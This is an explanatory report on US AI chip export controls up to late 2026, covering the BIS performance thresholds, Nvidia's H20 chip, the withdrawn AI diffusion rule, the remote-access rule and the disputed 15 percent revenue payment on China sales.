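# AI labs, chipmakers and US chip export policy in 2025: who wanted what, and why

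## Chip export controls and the companies involved

US export controls on AI chips forbid companies to sell the most powerful ones to certain countries without the government's permission. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the controls. The controls have mainly targeted China since October 2022. In 2025, the first year of Donald Trump's second term, the government withdrew a worldwide rule that the Biden administration had issued days before leaving office. It also stopped Nvidia from selling its H20 chip to China, then agreed to let the sales resume in return for a share of the revenue.

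The companies that depend on these chips disagreed about export controls, often in public. Nvidia, the largest designer of AI chips, wanted to sell to China. Anthropic, which builds the AI model Claude, wanted strict controls. Much of the dispute was about how useful a given chip would be to a Chinese buyer, which depends on technical details.

### What the chips do

A large AI model is a list of numbers called weights, often hundreds of billions of them. Nearly all the computation needed to build or use the model is multiplying these weights by other numbers and adding up the results. An ordinary processor does a few such operations at a time, while a graphics processing unit (GPU), a type of chip that Nvidia first sold for video games, does many thousands. GPUs made for data centres do little besides these operations.

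Developers need the chips for two jobs, training and inference. In training, they run enormous amounts of text or other data through the model and adjust the weights after each batch so its predictions improve. A big training run occupies thousands of chips for weeks or months, and the chips must constantly exchange results, so the speed of the links between them matters as well as the speed of each chip. Inference is using the finished model, for example to answer a question or write a program.

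Inference often depends more on how fast the chip can read its memory. A chatbot produces its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the chip has to read the model's weights from memory again for each token. A model with 70 billion weights of one byte each takes up 70 gigabytes (GB). Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of 2023, has a memory bandwidth of 3.35 terabytes per second (TB/s), so it needs about 21 milliseconds to read those weights once. The arithmetic for each token, roughly two operations per weight, takes less than a tenth of a millisecond at the chip's top speed. With a single user, the arithmetic units therefore sit idle almost all the time, and a chip with faster arithmetic but the same memory would produce answers no sooner.

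Operators partly get around this by answering many users in one pass, so the chip reads the weights once for all of them. Speed then depends more on how fast the chip does arithmetic. But each conversation also takes up its own memory, so the chip's memory capacity limits how many users can share a pass.

### How BIS controls a chip

BIS keeps a list of controlled goods, and its entry for AI chips (number 3A090) consists mostly of numerical thresholds. If a chip reaches them, the seller needs an export licence for the countries that the entry covers. BIS judges each application under a policy that it announces beforehand. From 2022 until January 2026, the policy for advanced chips going to China was a "presumption of denial", which made refusal almost certain, according to the law firm Fenwick. In February 2024, Nvidia's finance chief acknowledged that the government had not granted the company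 a single licence to ship restricted products to China (Fortune, 2024). By then, China's share of Nvidia's data-centre revenue had fallen from as much as a quarter to a mid-single-digit percentage.

The government can also impose a licence requirement immediately by writing to a single company. The chip controls began this way. On 26 August 2022 it told Nvidia that the A100, then its main AI chip, and the forthcoming H100 would need licences for export to China and Russia, according to the company filing quoted in WorldECR's *New licence requirement may force NVIDIA to 'transition' operations out of China*. AMD, a smaller rival, received a similar order for its MI250 chip. Fortune (2022) reported that Nvidia estimated it could lose up to $400 million in sales.

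Six weeks later the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) turned the letters into a general rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). BIS justified the rule by saying that China was using advanced computing to design and test weapons, including nuclear ones, to speed up military decisions and to monitor its citizens. The rule covered a chip only if it reached both a limit of 4,800 on a measure of arithmetic speed and a limit of 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) on the rate at which it could exchange data with other chips.

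The 2022 controls covered only chips that reached the limits for both arithmetic speed and link speed, so Nvidia needed to lower only one. For China, it made the A800, a version of the A100 with the same arithmetic speed but a link speed of 400 GB/s, and then slowed the H100's link to make the H800. Both were legal to sell there. A slower link hampers training, because chips exchange so much data, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) concluded that the effect was small. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the agency wrote that some chips outside the 2022 limits offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability".

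The October 2023 rule therefore dropped the link-speed test. BIS kept the 4,800 limit on arithmetic, renaming the measure total processing performance (TPP), and added a second measure, performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres. BIS meant the density measure to stop Chinese companies from buying more, smaller chips that together equalled a forbidden one. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggests that BIS did not simply lower the TPP limit to 1,600 because that would also have covered gaming chips and discontinued data-centre chips, which officials did not want to control. An old chip can reach a TPP of 1,600 only by being large, so its density is low.

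The result was two tiers. For chips designed or marketed for data centres, the thresholds and their consequences for a sale to China were as follows.

| Tier | TPP | Performance density | Requirement in the 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper | 4,800 or more | any | licence, with a presumption of denial |
| Upper | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | licence, with a presumption of denial |
| Lower | 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 | notice to BIS, which has 25 days to object |
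| Lower | 1,600 or more (under 4,800) | 3.2 to under 5.92 | notice to BIS, which has 25 days to object |

A data-centre chip below all four thresholds could be exported without a licence or notice, unless another rule applied, such as a ban on a particular buyer. The A800 and H800 now fell into the upper tier. Nvidia listed both in its filing on the new rule, along with the RTX 4090, a gaming card.

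BIS also used the rule to extend the chip controls to 43 more countries by CSET's count, mostly in the Middle East, Africa and Central Asia, and to cover Chinese companies' subsidiaries anywhere in the world. BIS wanted to prevent diversion, in which intermediaries move controlled chips to a forbidden buyer. The rule did not restrict remote access, so a Chinese company could still rent computing power on the same chips from an American cloud company.

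### The H20

Nvidia responded to the 2023 rule as it had to the first, with new chips for China. The South China Morning Post's *Tech war* names the H20, L20 and L2. The H20 was the strongest and the one Washington argued over in 2025. Its specifications show how closely Nvidia designed it around the rule.

Entry 3A090, as it stood in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), defines total processing performance (TPP) as 2 × MacTOPS × the bit length of the operation. MacTOPS is how many trillion multiply-and-add steps the chip can do per second. Manufacturers' datasheets count each step as two operations, so in practice TPP is the advertised operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length. If the chip works at several bit lengths, the highest result counts.

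For the H20, Wccftech's *NVIDIA's China-Compliant H20 GPU Has 41% Fewer Cores & 28% Lower Performance* gives 296 trillion operations per second at 8 bits and 148 trillion at 16 bits. Either way the answer is the same:

296 × 8 = 148 × 16 = 2,368

The H20's total processing performance (TPP) of 2,368 is 32 points, or 1.3 percent, below the 2,400 threshold. The chip is a cut-down H100 with a silicon die of about 814 square millimetres, so its performance density is 2,368 ÷ 814 = 2.9. TweakTown's *NVIDIA's tweaked H20 AI GPU enters mass production in Q2 2024* (2024) reports the same figure. The density threshold for the H20 is 3.2 because its TPP is above 1,600. If the chip had exceeded either threshold, Nvidia would have had to notify BIS and give the agency a chance to object. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, described Nvidia's new chips as "perfectly straddling the line" on both measures.

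For the H100 one has to be a little careful. Nvidia advertises 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second, but that number assumes sparsity, a technique in which the chip skips some of the multiplications by zero. BIS counts only dense operations, without the shortcut, which halves the figure to 1,979 and gives a TPP of 15,832. By this measure the H20 has 15 percent of the H100's power. (The "28% lower" in Wccftech's headline comes from one synthetic test and has nothing to do with the measure in the rule.)

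The table also includes the H200, a later chip that, according to Nvidia's specifications, has the same arithmetic speed as the H100 but much more memory.

| | H20 | H100 | H200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense 8-bit operations per second (trillions) | 296 | 1,979 | 1,979 |
| TPP | 2,368 | 15,832 | 15,832 |
| Performance density | 2.9 | 19.4 | 19.4 |
| Memory | 96 GB | 80 GB | 141 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 4.0 TB/s | 3.35 TB/s | 4.8 TB/s |
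| Link to other chips | 900 GB/s | 900 GB/s | 900 GB/s |

The 2023 thresholds did not cover memory bandwidth, so Nvidia could give the H20 more of it than the H100 had. BIS had also dropped the link-speed threshold, so the H20's link could run at 900 GB/s, more than twice the A800's 400 GB/s, as Guru3D notes.

The H20 reads the weights of the 70-billion-weight model in 17.5 milliseconds and the H100 takes 21, so a single user would get answers about 19 percent faster from the H20, even though it has only 15 percent of the H100's TPP. That roughly agrees with SemiAnalysis, which put one of the China chips more than 20 percent ahead of the H100 at running language models. But on the same peak figures, arithmetic becomes the bottleneck for the H20 once it serves about 37 users in a pass, and for the H100 only at about 295. The H100 would still be much better for a busy service that can fill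 large batches, and for training models. The H20 is best suited to long conversations, which reach the limits of memory before those of arithmetic.

Although the H20 is weak at training, a buyer can still use it for that purpose by connecting many of the chips. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that wanted the chip restricted, argued in April 2025 that China's Tencent had already installed H20s in a facility used to train a large model. The group thought this "very likely in breach" of a separate US ban on supplying chips for Chinese supercomputers, according to Fidelity's *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*. The threshold for a supercomputer is not very high by AI standards. One test is 200 petaflops (200 thousand trillion operations per second) at 32 bits within 41,600 cubic feet. About 4,500 H20s would reach that speed, at 44 trillion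 operations per second each.

The US government later began to restrict chips by bandwidth. When it restricted the H20 in April 2025, it also required licences for any chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two, according to a filing by Nvidia (2025). In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allowed case-by-case review for chips up to about the level of the H200, with ceilings of 21,000 on total processing performance (TPP) and 6,500 GB/s on memory bandwidth.

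### Who makes the chips and who uses them

Nvidia and AMD design and sell AI chips, which are manufactured by other companies, mainly TSMC in Taiwan. Cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle buy huge numbers of chips for their data centres, and either use the computing power themselves or rent it out. In early 2024, large cloud providers accounted for more than half of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, according to Nvidia's *Q4FY24 CFO Commentary*. Google, Amazon and Microsoft also design their own AI chips, so they compete with Nvidia as well as buying from it.

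Frontier labs, which train the most capable models, are at the end of this chain. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computing power from cloud companies, while Google DeepMind can use the chips of its parent company, Google. The labs sell no chips, so they lose no chip revenue when the US government closes the Chinese market, and Chinese labs with more computing power would be their direct rivals. But the labs' spending increasingly supports the chipmakers' sales. In August 2026, Nvidia (2026) described several frontier labs expanding at once, where a year earlier "one lab alone was driving the buildout". Some chipmakers and cloud companies also own stakes in the labs they supply.

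### The main US decisions of 2025

- 15 January: The outgoing Biden administration sets worldwide licence requirements and country limits in the AI diffusion rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025).
- 9 April: The government tells Nvidia that it needs a licence to sell the H20 to China; the new controls also cover AMD's MI308, as Fortune (2025) reported.
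- 13 May: The Commerce Department announces that it is withdrawing the AI diffusion rule.
- July: The Trump administration reverses course and signals that it may allow H20 sales to China, according to Fortune (2025).
- August: Nvidia and AMD agree to give the US government 15 percent of their revenue from certain chip sales to China.
- 8 December: Trump announces that he will allow sales of the H200 and AMD's MI325X to China in exchange for a 25 percent fee, according to JD Supra.

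## The AI diffusion rule and its withdrawal

Before January 2025, companies needed a licence to sell advanced AI chips only to the countries that the 2023 rule covered, China above all, and to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere. The AI diffusion rule extended the requirement to the whole world, with listed exceptions. The Biden administration announced the rule on 13 January 2025 and gave companies until 15 May to comply. Two days before that deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce it.

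In the rule's preamble, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) warned that advanced models could help people without expert training make chemical or biological weapons, and could support cyberattacks and mass surveillance. BIS also expected large benefits if trusted companies ran such models securely. It therefore wanted American chips to spread, but with conditions. The White House fact sheet *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) described the administration's goal as a world whose AI "runs on American rails", with the most advanced models trained in the United States.

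### Who could buy how many chips

The rule sorted countries into three groups. The top group consisted of the United States and 18 allies, such as Britain, Japan and Denmark. The bottom group consisted of the countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, which remained under existing bans. All other countries were in the middle group. In his post *America Last?*, Ken Glueck (2025), an executive vice president of the cloud company Oracle, counted about 143 of them, including Switzerland, Poland, Israel, India and Brazil.

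A buyer's headquarters mattered as well as its location, so a Chinese company's London office did not count as British. A British company in Britain could buy as many chips as it liked, but it first had to sign a certificate, according to the archived rule text in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025). The buyer promised not to pass the chips to companies outside the top group without permission, and not to rent them to such companies for training the most advanced models.

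For the middle group, the rule set a cap on each country of 790 million in total processing performance (TPP). At the H100's TPP of 15,832, the number of H100s a country could import under the cap was:

790,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 49,900

The White House fact sheet gave the cap as 50,000 advanced GPUs per country. BIS measured the cap in total processing performance (TPP) rather than the number of chips, so half as many chips would have used it up if each were twice as fast as an H100. A government could double its country's cap by signing an agreement with the United States on export controls, technology security and clean energy.

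Small orders needed no licence and did not count towards the cap. The rule allowed each buyer up to 26.9 million TPP per calendar year:

26,900,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 1,699

That would be enough for a university or a hospital, and the White House expected the overwhelming majority of orders to fall below it.

Companies that ran large data centres could apply for a standing approval instead of a licence for each shipment. The rule offered two kinds of approval, one for "universal" operators from the top group and one for "national" operators from almost anywhere. Both required operators to meet strict security standards, including FedRAMP High, which US agencies apply to cloud services holding their most sensitive unclassified data.

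| Route | Who could use it | Limit, in H100s or equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Allied buyer | companies based and headquartered in the top group | none, once the buyer had signed the certificate |
| Small order | buyers in the middle group | about 1,700 a year per buyer |
| Ordinary licence | buyers in the middle group | about 50,000 per country, or 100,000 with a government agreement |
| National operator | companies headquartered outside the arms-embargoed countries | 320,000 over two years |
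| Universal operator | companies headquartered in the top group | 7 percent of the operator's worldwide capacity in any one middle-group country |

The country cap was less restrictive than it looks. BIS explained in *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) that chips going to approved operators would not count against it. A single approved national operator in Poland could therefore have bought more than six times as many chips as the cap allowed for all unapproved buyers there combined.

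Universal operators could also place no more than half of their capacity outside the United States, and no more than a quarter in the whole middle group. Glueck calls these two limits and the 7 percent limit the "50/25/7 percent" rule. An American cloud company with the equivalent of a million H100s would have had to keep at least 500,000 at home, and could have put up to 250,000 in the middle group, with no more than 70,000 of them in any one country.

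### The control on model weights

The rule also restricted the export of model weights, which no US export control had done before. Anyone who copies a model's weights can run the model without paying to train it, so BIS reasoned that controlling chips would achieve little if the weights could leak. The control covered closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, if training had taken more than 10^26 operations. In practice, this meant models from companies like OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights, were exempt.

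A lab could still send the weights to a data centre in most of the world if a company from the top group controlled them and the site met the security standards. The control also covered fine-tuned versions of a model, and models that foreign companies trained abroad on chips subject to US rules. Cloud companies were supposed to treat it as a new warning sign if a customer from outside the top group wanted to train a model of this size on their machines, and to ask whether the customer planned to take the weights abroad.

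### What the companies objected to

Nvidia opposed the rule as soon as the government announced it (Nextgov, *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls*, 2025), arguing that worldwide limits would weaken American competitiveness. In February 2025, Microsoft asked the Trump administration to lift the limits on how many chips friendly countries could have. Oracle made the most detailed case against the rule in Glueck's post that month.

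Some of Glueck's complaints were about how the rule grouped countries. He thought the top group was much too small and could find no consistent standard behind it. Israel ended up in the same group as Yemen. A leaked draft had put 20 countries in the top group, but two weeks later Switzerland and Poland had dropped out for no reason he could see.

Glueck objected mainly to the percentages. A universal operator that put the full 7 percent in each country would reach its 25 percent limit after about three and a half countries. He concluded that most of the world would get no chips from these operators. That does not follow, because 7 percent was a maximum. The company with a million H100s could also have spread its 250,000 evenly, at about 1,750 for each of 143 countries, and buyers could have used the other routes. But a large AI data centre needs tens of thousands of chips, so he was probably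 right that a few countries would have taken most of them.

He also pointed out that an operator's limit in one country depended on what it did elsewhere. If the same company added 500,000 chips in the United States, its allowance for Brazil would rise from 70,000 to 105,000, although nothing in Brazil had changed. This makes more sense as a way to keep most computing power in the United States, the administration's other aim, than as a defence against diversion, for which it makes little sense.

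Oracle also objected to the security standards. According to the fact sheet, chip sales to the 18 allies would face "no restrictions", but a universal operator had to meet FedRAMP High in its data centres there as well. Glueck wrote that no data centre abroad could meet the standard, because it requires a location under US jurisdiction.

Glueck argued that chips in a cloud company's data centre pose little risk because the company owns them and knows where they are and how customers use them. This is a good answer to concerns about smuggling but a weaker one to concerns about remote access, since a Chinese lab that rents the chips doesn't need to move them.

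The objection with the widest consequences was that customers would turn to China. Glueck cited the Chinese lab DeepSeek, which had released its R1 model a few weeks earlier and, according to early reports, had trained it on weaker chips. He predicted that countries short of American chips would run models like DeepSeek's on Chinese clouds, and that their spending would fund China's chip industry. DeepSeek is only partial evidence for this, because it showed that a Chinese company could build a good model but not that Chinese factories could make enough chips for 143 countries. Glueck also acknowledged that China's alternatives might be "inferior for now".

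Oracle and the Biden administration both broadly wanted the world to run its AI on American technology, but they disagreed about whether the government could achieve that while rationing the chips.

They also disagreed about whether the government had consulted industry. Glueck wrote that it had not, while the White House referred to ten months of talks that included industry representatives. Both accounts may be fair, because the government had talked to companies but had not published a proposal for comment before issuing the rule. Glueck asked the government to withdraw the rule and start again with a published proposal. BIS eventually received 67 comments (BIS, 2025), but by then the new administration had already given up on the rule.

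Glueck still supported restrictions on China, calling the ban on the bottom group appropriate and crediting export controls with holding back China's chip industry. "U.S. industry does not oppose greater export controls in this space," he wrote. He could speak for Oracle, but hardly for Nvidia, which was then selling the H20 in China and would soon fight to keep doing so.

The companies therefore disagreed about exports to countries like Poland and Malaysia as well as to China, and they divided differently on each question. Oracle agreed with Nvidia about friendly countries but accepted strict limits on China. Anthropic also wanted strict limits on China, but it supported the diffusion rule and asked the government to tighten parts of it.

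### The withdrawal

The Trump administration's reasons for withdrawing the rule in May 2025 sounded much like the industry's. BIS called the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and promised a much simpler one, according to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*. BIS also said the rule had damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them "second-tier status", the risk-research firm Kharon reported. Jeffrey Kessler, who ran BIS, told his staff not to enforce the rule, according to Reed Smith's *BIS plans to rescind Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule* (2025).

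BIS issued three guidance documents the same day, which Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025) lists. All of them were about China:

- **Huawei's chips.** BIS warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips, the main Chinese alternative to Nvidia's, would violate US export controls anywhere in the world. It relied on General Prohibition 10, which forbids people to deal in goods when they know that someone has broken the export rules in connection with them.
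- **Training Chinese models.** A policy statement warned companies about letting Chinese developers train AI models on American chips. It rested on "catch-all" controls, under which a sale that normally needs no licence can require one if the seller knows of a forbidden use.
- **Diversion.** BIS gave companies advice on protecting their supply chains, with warning signs that a buyer might be passing chips on.

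The guidance set no new numerical limits on any country. For the moment, the administration had accepted Oracle's distinction between restricting China and restricting other countries.

### Eighteen months without enforcement

Commerce had announced that it would formally rescind the rule and publish a replacement, but for a long time it did neither, and the rule remained in the regulations. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by the office that audits the government for Congress, describes two versions of the May 2025 press release. In one, Commerce "announced" a rescission, and in the other it had only "initiated" one. Commerce later told GAO that the second version was correct.

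On 26 February 2026, BIS sent a final rule to the White House office that reviews regulations. The government's regulatory agenda described the project as a partial rescission, with a "more streamlined framework" to follow. BIS withdrew the draft in March, according to Chemical Facility Security News (*BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule*, 2026).

Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, had asked GAO whether the press release was itself a rule. Federal agencies have to submit new rules to Congress before they take effect, and Congress can then vote to overturn them. In May 2026 GAO concluded that Commerce's decision not to enforce the diffusion rule against anyone did count as a rule, which Commerce had never submitted to Congress. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) advised exporters to keep checking their sales against the diffusion rule, since it remained legally in effect and the government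 has five years to bring a case.

The delay may also have opened a gap in the controls on China. The diffusion rule had merged the older licence requirements into a worldwide one, so when Commerce stopped enforcing the rule, it was unclear how many of the older requirements still applied. On 31 May 2026 the department issued guidance that chips going to companies headquartered in China needed a licence even if the buyer was elsewhere. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* (2026) reported that Chinese companies' subsidiaries in places like Malaysia might have been buying Nvidia's best chips for almost a year. How many they bought, if any, is unknown. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that Trump administration officials disputed that there had been a gap.

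### The rule of November 2026

BIS formally rescinded the diffusion rule on 19 November 2026, a year and a half after the announcement. It did so as part of a longer rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which removed the worldwide licence requirement. The new rule also ended the control on model weights, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains, but kept an exception for chips sent abroad for manufacturing. BIS normally writes export controls itself, but its press release (BIS, 2026) described this rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council.

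No new worldwide system had replaced the diffusion rule by early December 2026. The November rule brought back some much narrower limits on third countries. Chips for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence because BIS considers the risk of diversion there higher than normal. BIS can add other countries to the list. The rule does not cap the number of chips.

The rule also restricts remote access. BIS had held since 2009 that renting out computing power was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Sellers now need a licence if they know that a data centre will supply more than 12 million TPP (about 758 H100s, at 15,832 TPP each) to companies headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country. Data centres that already supplied more than this got 90 days to obtain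 a licence. BIS exempted the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies.

For American cloud companies, the result was better than the diffusion rule in one respect and worse in another. The licence requirement for the five countries does not apply to chips for companies headquartered in the United States if the seller reports the shipments. Oracle can fill a data centre in Malaysia without a licence or a percentage limit, while a Malaysian competitor has to apply. But if Oracle wants to rent more than the equivalent of 758 H100s there to a Chinese AI lab, the chips need a licence.

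## The H20 ban, its reversal and the 15 percent payment

A month before it dropped the diffusion rule, the Trump administration tightened the controls on China by restricting the H20, the strongest chip that Nvidia could still sell there. Nellis reported for Reuters that Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, had been ordering more H20s to meet demand for DeepSeek's cheap models. Within four months the administration had banned the chip, promised to allow it again and asked for a share of the revenue. By the time Nvidia had its licences, Chinese officials were telling companies not to buy the chip.

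### The April ban

In early April 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, attended a dinner at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's club in Florida. News reports then claimed that the administration had decided not to restrict the H20, according to Data Center Dynamics' *US govt imposes restrictions on Nvidia H20s*. On 14 April, Nvidia announced a plan to build up to $500 billion worth of AI servers in the United States.

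The government restricted the H20 despite the dinner and the investment plan. It told Nvidia on 9 April that the chip needed an export licence, and on 14 April, the day the plan was announced, it added that the requirement would last indefinitely. Nvidia told investors the next day in its *Form 8-K* (2025). The requirement applied to China and the other arms-embargoed countries, and to companies with headquarters or a parent company in any of them. Officials cited the risk that the H20 would be used in, or diverted to, a Chinese supercomputer. The Institute for Progress had raised the same concern about Tencent that month.

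In the filing, Nvidia warned of charges of up to $5.5 billion for H20 inventory and purchase commitments. Nvidia (2025) reported in May that the final charge was $4.5 billion. During the quarter in which the ban took effect, the company sold $4.6 billion worth of H20s before the ban and could not deliver another $2.5 billion worth. The combined $7.1 billion was about 15 percent of what Nvidia's revenue would have been if it had shipped everything. It expected to lose a further $8 billion of H20 sales in the following quarter.

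Nvidia could afford these large sums. Its revenue for the quarter still rose 69 percent from a year earlier, to $44.1 billion. The ban did more harm to its gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs. That margin was 61 percent, and would have been 71.3 percent without the charge.

The same restriction covered AMD's MI308. AMD said it would apply for licences but had no assurance of getting them, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia, AMD Face New Restrictions on Chip Exports to China* (2025). For 2025, AMD reported a net charge of about $440 million on the chip, after reversing $360 million of earlier charges late in the year. The initial charges must therefore have been about $800 million.

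### The July reversal

The ban lasted about three months. Huang met Trump at the White House on 10 July, and on 14 July Nvidia announced that the government had assured it of licences for the H20. AMD said the Commerce Department would review its applications too.

One of the three reasons officials gave for changing their minds was the trade talks with China. The administration presented the approvals as part of a deal that Washington and Beijing had reached earlier in the year. Export Compliance Daily's *US Cut of Chip Export Revenue to China Raises Legal Questions* called this a rare case of the United States bargaining over a national security restriction. According to the Congressional Research Service, some former officials objected, pointing out that the United States had previously refused China's attempts to negotiate on such terms. A trade deal may be worth having, but it does nothing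 to reduce the risk officials had named in April, that the chips could be used in a Chinese supercomputer.

Another argument for allowing the sales was that the chip was out of date. Trump called the H20 "obsolete" and said that China already had an equivalent under a different name. He was partly right, since Nvidia had much better chips by then. But the H20 was still good at running models, and Chinese companies wanted it for that as well as for training. It was also not meaningfully more outdated than it had been in April, when the government considered it good enough for a supercomputer.

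The third reason was dependence. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said on CNBC in July that he wanted Chinese developers to become hooked on American technology. This is a version of the American technology stack argument, which Nvidia had been making for some time. It fits badly with Trump's reason, because if China already had a chip like the H20, its developers would have little cause to depend on Nvidia's. The argument works better if the H20 was clearly superior to what Chinese companies could buy at home, but then selling it also gave them something of value.

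### The deal between Trump and Huang

Nvidia had an assurance in July but still needed the licences. Huang met Trump again on 6 August, and the Commerce Department began to issue H20 licences two days later, according to a Financial Times report cited in *Nvidia, AMD agree to pay US 15% of China chip sale revenue* (Lowenkron and Sasso, 2025). Fortune dates the first licences to July. That weekend the press learned that, in exchange for the licences, Nvidia would give the government 15 percent of its revenue from H20 sales in China, and AMD would give 15 percent of its revenue from the MI308.

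At a news conference on 11 August, Trump said that Huang had asked him to let Nvidia sell the H20 in China, and that he had replied, "I want you to pay us as a country something." Ruwitch (2025) reported in *Trump says Nvidia will hand the U.S. 15% of its H20 chip* that Trump asked for 20 percent and Huang talked him down to 15. Trump also said that he might allow a weakened version of Blackwell, then Nvidia's newest generation of chips, for 30 to 50 percent. Nvidia would not confirm the 15 percent figure and said only that it followed the government's rules.

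There were no published rules for the payment. A BIS official told Export Compliance Daily that the agency had not been involved in the deal and that some of its career staff, including lawyers, learned of it from the news. Another official said the licences did not list the payment as a condition. White House spokeswoman Karoline Leavitt said the Commerce Department was still working out "the legality of it, the mechanics of it", according to Tom's Hardware's *White House confirms it's still figuring out the legality*.

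Two weeks later Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said the government had expressed an "expectation" of 15 percent but had not published a regulation requiring it. *Nvidia still isn't sure if it can sell chips to China* (Gordon, 2025) also quotes a filing in which Nvidia warned that such a request could expose it to lawsuits, raise its costs and help competitors that did not have to pay.

Nvidia's own forecast gives an idea of the sums involved. The company thought that it could sell between $2 billion and $5 billion worth of H20s in the quarter to late October 2025 if the political problems eased. The government's share would have been:

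0.15 × $2 billion = $300 million

0.15 × $5 billion = $750 million

To earn as much per chip as before, Nvidia would have had to raise its price by about 18 percent (1 ÷ 0.85 = 1.18). It said it might not be able to pass the whole cost on to customers. Huang still had good reason to accept 85 percent of the price rather than nothing, because Nvidia had already written off billions of dollars' worth of H20 stock and purchases.

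The government stood to gain much less relative to its size. A Wall Street firm cited by the Tax Policy Center expected about $2 billion in revenue, which would require sales of more than $13 billion and would still be a tiny share of the federal budget. The precedent mattered more. Fortune's *There's a small problem with Trump's export deal with Nvidia and AMD* (2025) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the deal a "beta test" and said the government might do the same in other industries. Peter Harrell, who had worked on the National Security Council under Biden, worried that agencies would start issuing licences that harmed national security to raise money. Members of both parties in Congress also criticised the deal. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, questioned its legal basis, and Raja Krishnamoorthi, its senior Democrat, called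 it "a dangerous misuse of export controls".

### Whether the payment was legal

The Constitution's Export Clause forbids any federal "Tax or Duty" on goods exported from a state. The Supreme Court reads this ban broadly. It has struck down taxes on export bills of lading (the documents that accompany shipped goods) and on marine insurance for exports, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026). Taking 15 percent of the sale itself seems to burden exports more directly than either tax.

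The government may charge exporters a user fee for a service it provides. But the fee has to reasonably match the exporter's use of the service, and courts are suspicious of a fee that rises with the value of the goods. Reviewing a licence for $5 billion worth of chips does not cost a hundred times as much as reviewing one for $50 million, yet Nvidia would have owed a hundred times as much. The State Department charges arms manufacturers a fee, as Tom's Hardware notes, but that fee is fixed and based in statute.

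The other main objection is based on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which gives BIS its powers over exports. Under the act, "no fee may be charged in connection with" an application for an export licence. Thea Kendler, who oversaw export licensing during the Biden administration, thought this made the legal authority for the payment "murky", even if the deal was separate from the licensing process.

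Vivian Dong, a lawyer at the non-profit Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, goes further in *Trump's Illegal AI Chip Export Controls, and Who Can Challenge Them* (2026). She argues that the payment was a tax, whatever the administration called it, and that only Congress can create taxes. She relies on a Supreme Court case about cable television in which the court distinguished a fee that covers the cost of a service from a charge that raises general revenue. By Trump's own description, the 15 percent was a charge to raise general revenue, since he asked for money for the country and mentioned no costs.

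The administration never published a full legal defence, but it had several arguments available. The simplest is that the payment was neither a tax nor a fee because it was voluntary. Nvidia and AMD agreed to it, no regulation required it and the licences did not mention it. Reason's *Trump Administration Plans To Tax More American Companies on Overseas Sales* (2025) suggested that the arrangement might survive legally. Trump's account of the negotiation weakens the argument that the payment was voluntary. If he would not have released the chips without the money, the companies had about as much choice as anyone who has to pay for a permit they need.

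The government could instead call the payment a condition of the licence. BIS has wide discretion over licences and often attaches conditions to them, and courts are reluctant to second-guess decisions about national security. The 2018 act also shields BIS from most ordinary lawsuits over its decisions. But a condition to pay money looks very much like the fee the act forbids. Dong argues that courts can still step in when an agency breaks a clear and specific prohibition like this one.

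The two defences are hard to use together. If the payment is only loosely connected to the licence, it is easier to argue that there was no licence fee, but the government has no obvious way to make a company pay. Threatening to withhold licences would restore the connection.

The administration had a better argument against the Export Clause objection, because TSMC makes the H20 in Taiwan and Nvidia could ship it to China from there without bringing it to the United States. The clause refers to goods exported "from any State", and some courts have applied it only to goods that leave American soil, though the Supreme Court has not settled the point. The 2018 act's bar on licence fees also applies to licences for foreign-made chips, so for the H20 it was probably harder to overcome than the constitutional objection, which got more attention.

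Bessent also defended the payment on policy grounds, arguing that the H20 posed no national security concern, so the government sacrificed no security by selling permission. That raises the question of why Nvidia needed permission at all. Krishnamoorthi addressed the opposite case, saying that if the sales were dangerous, the government should prohibit them rather than make money from them.

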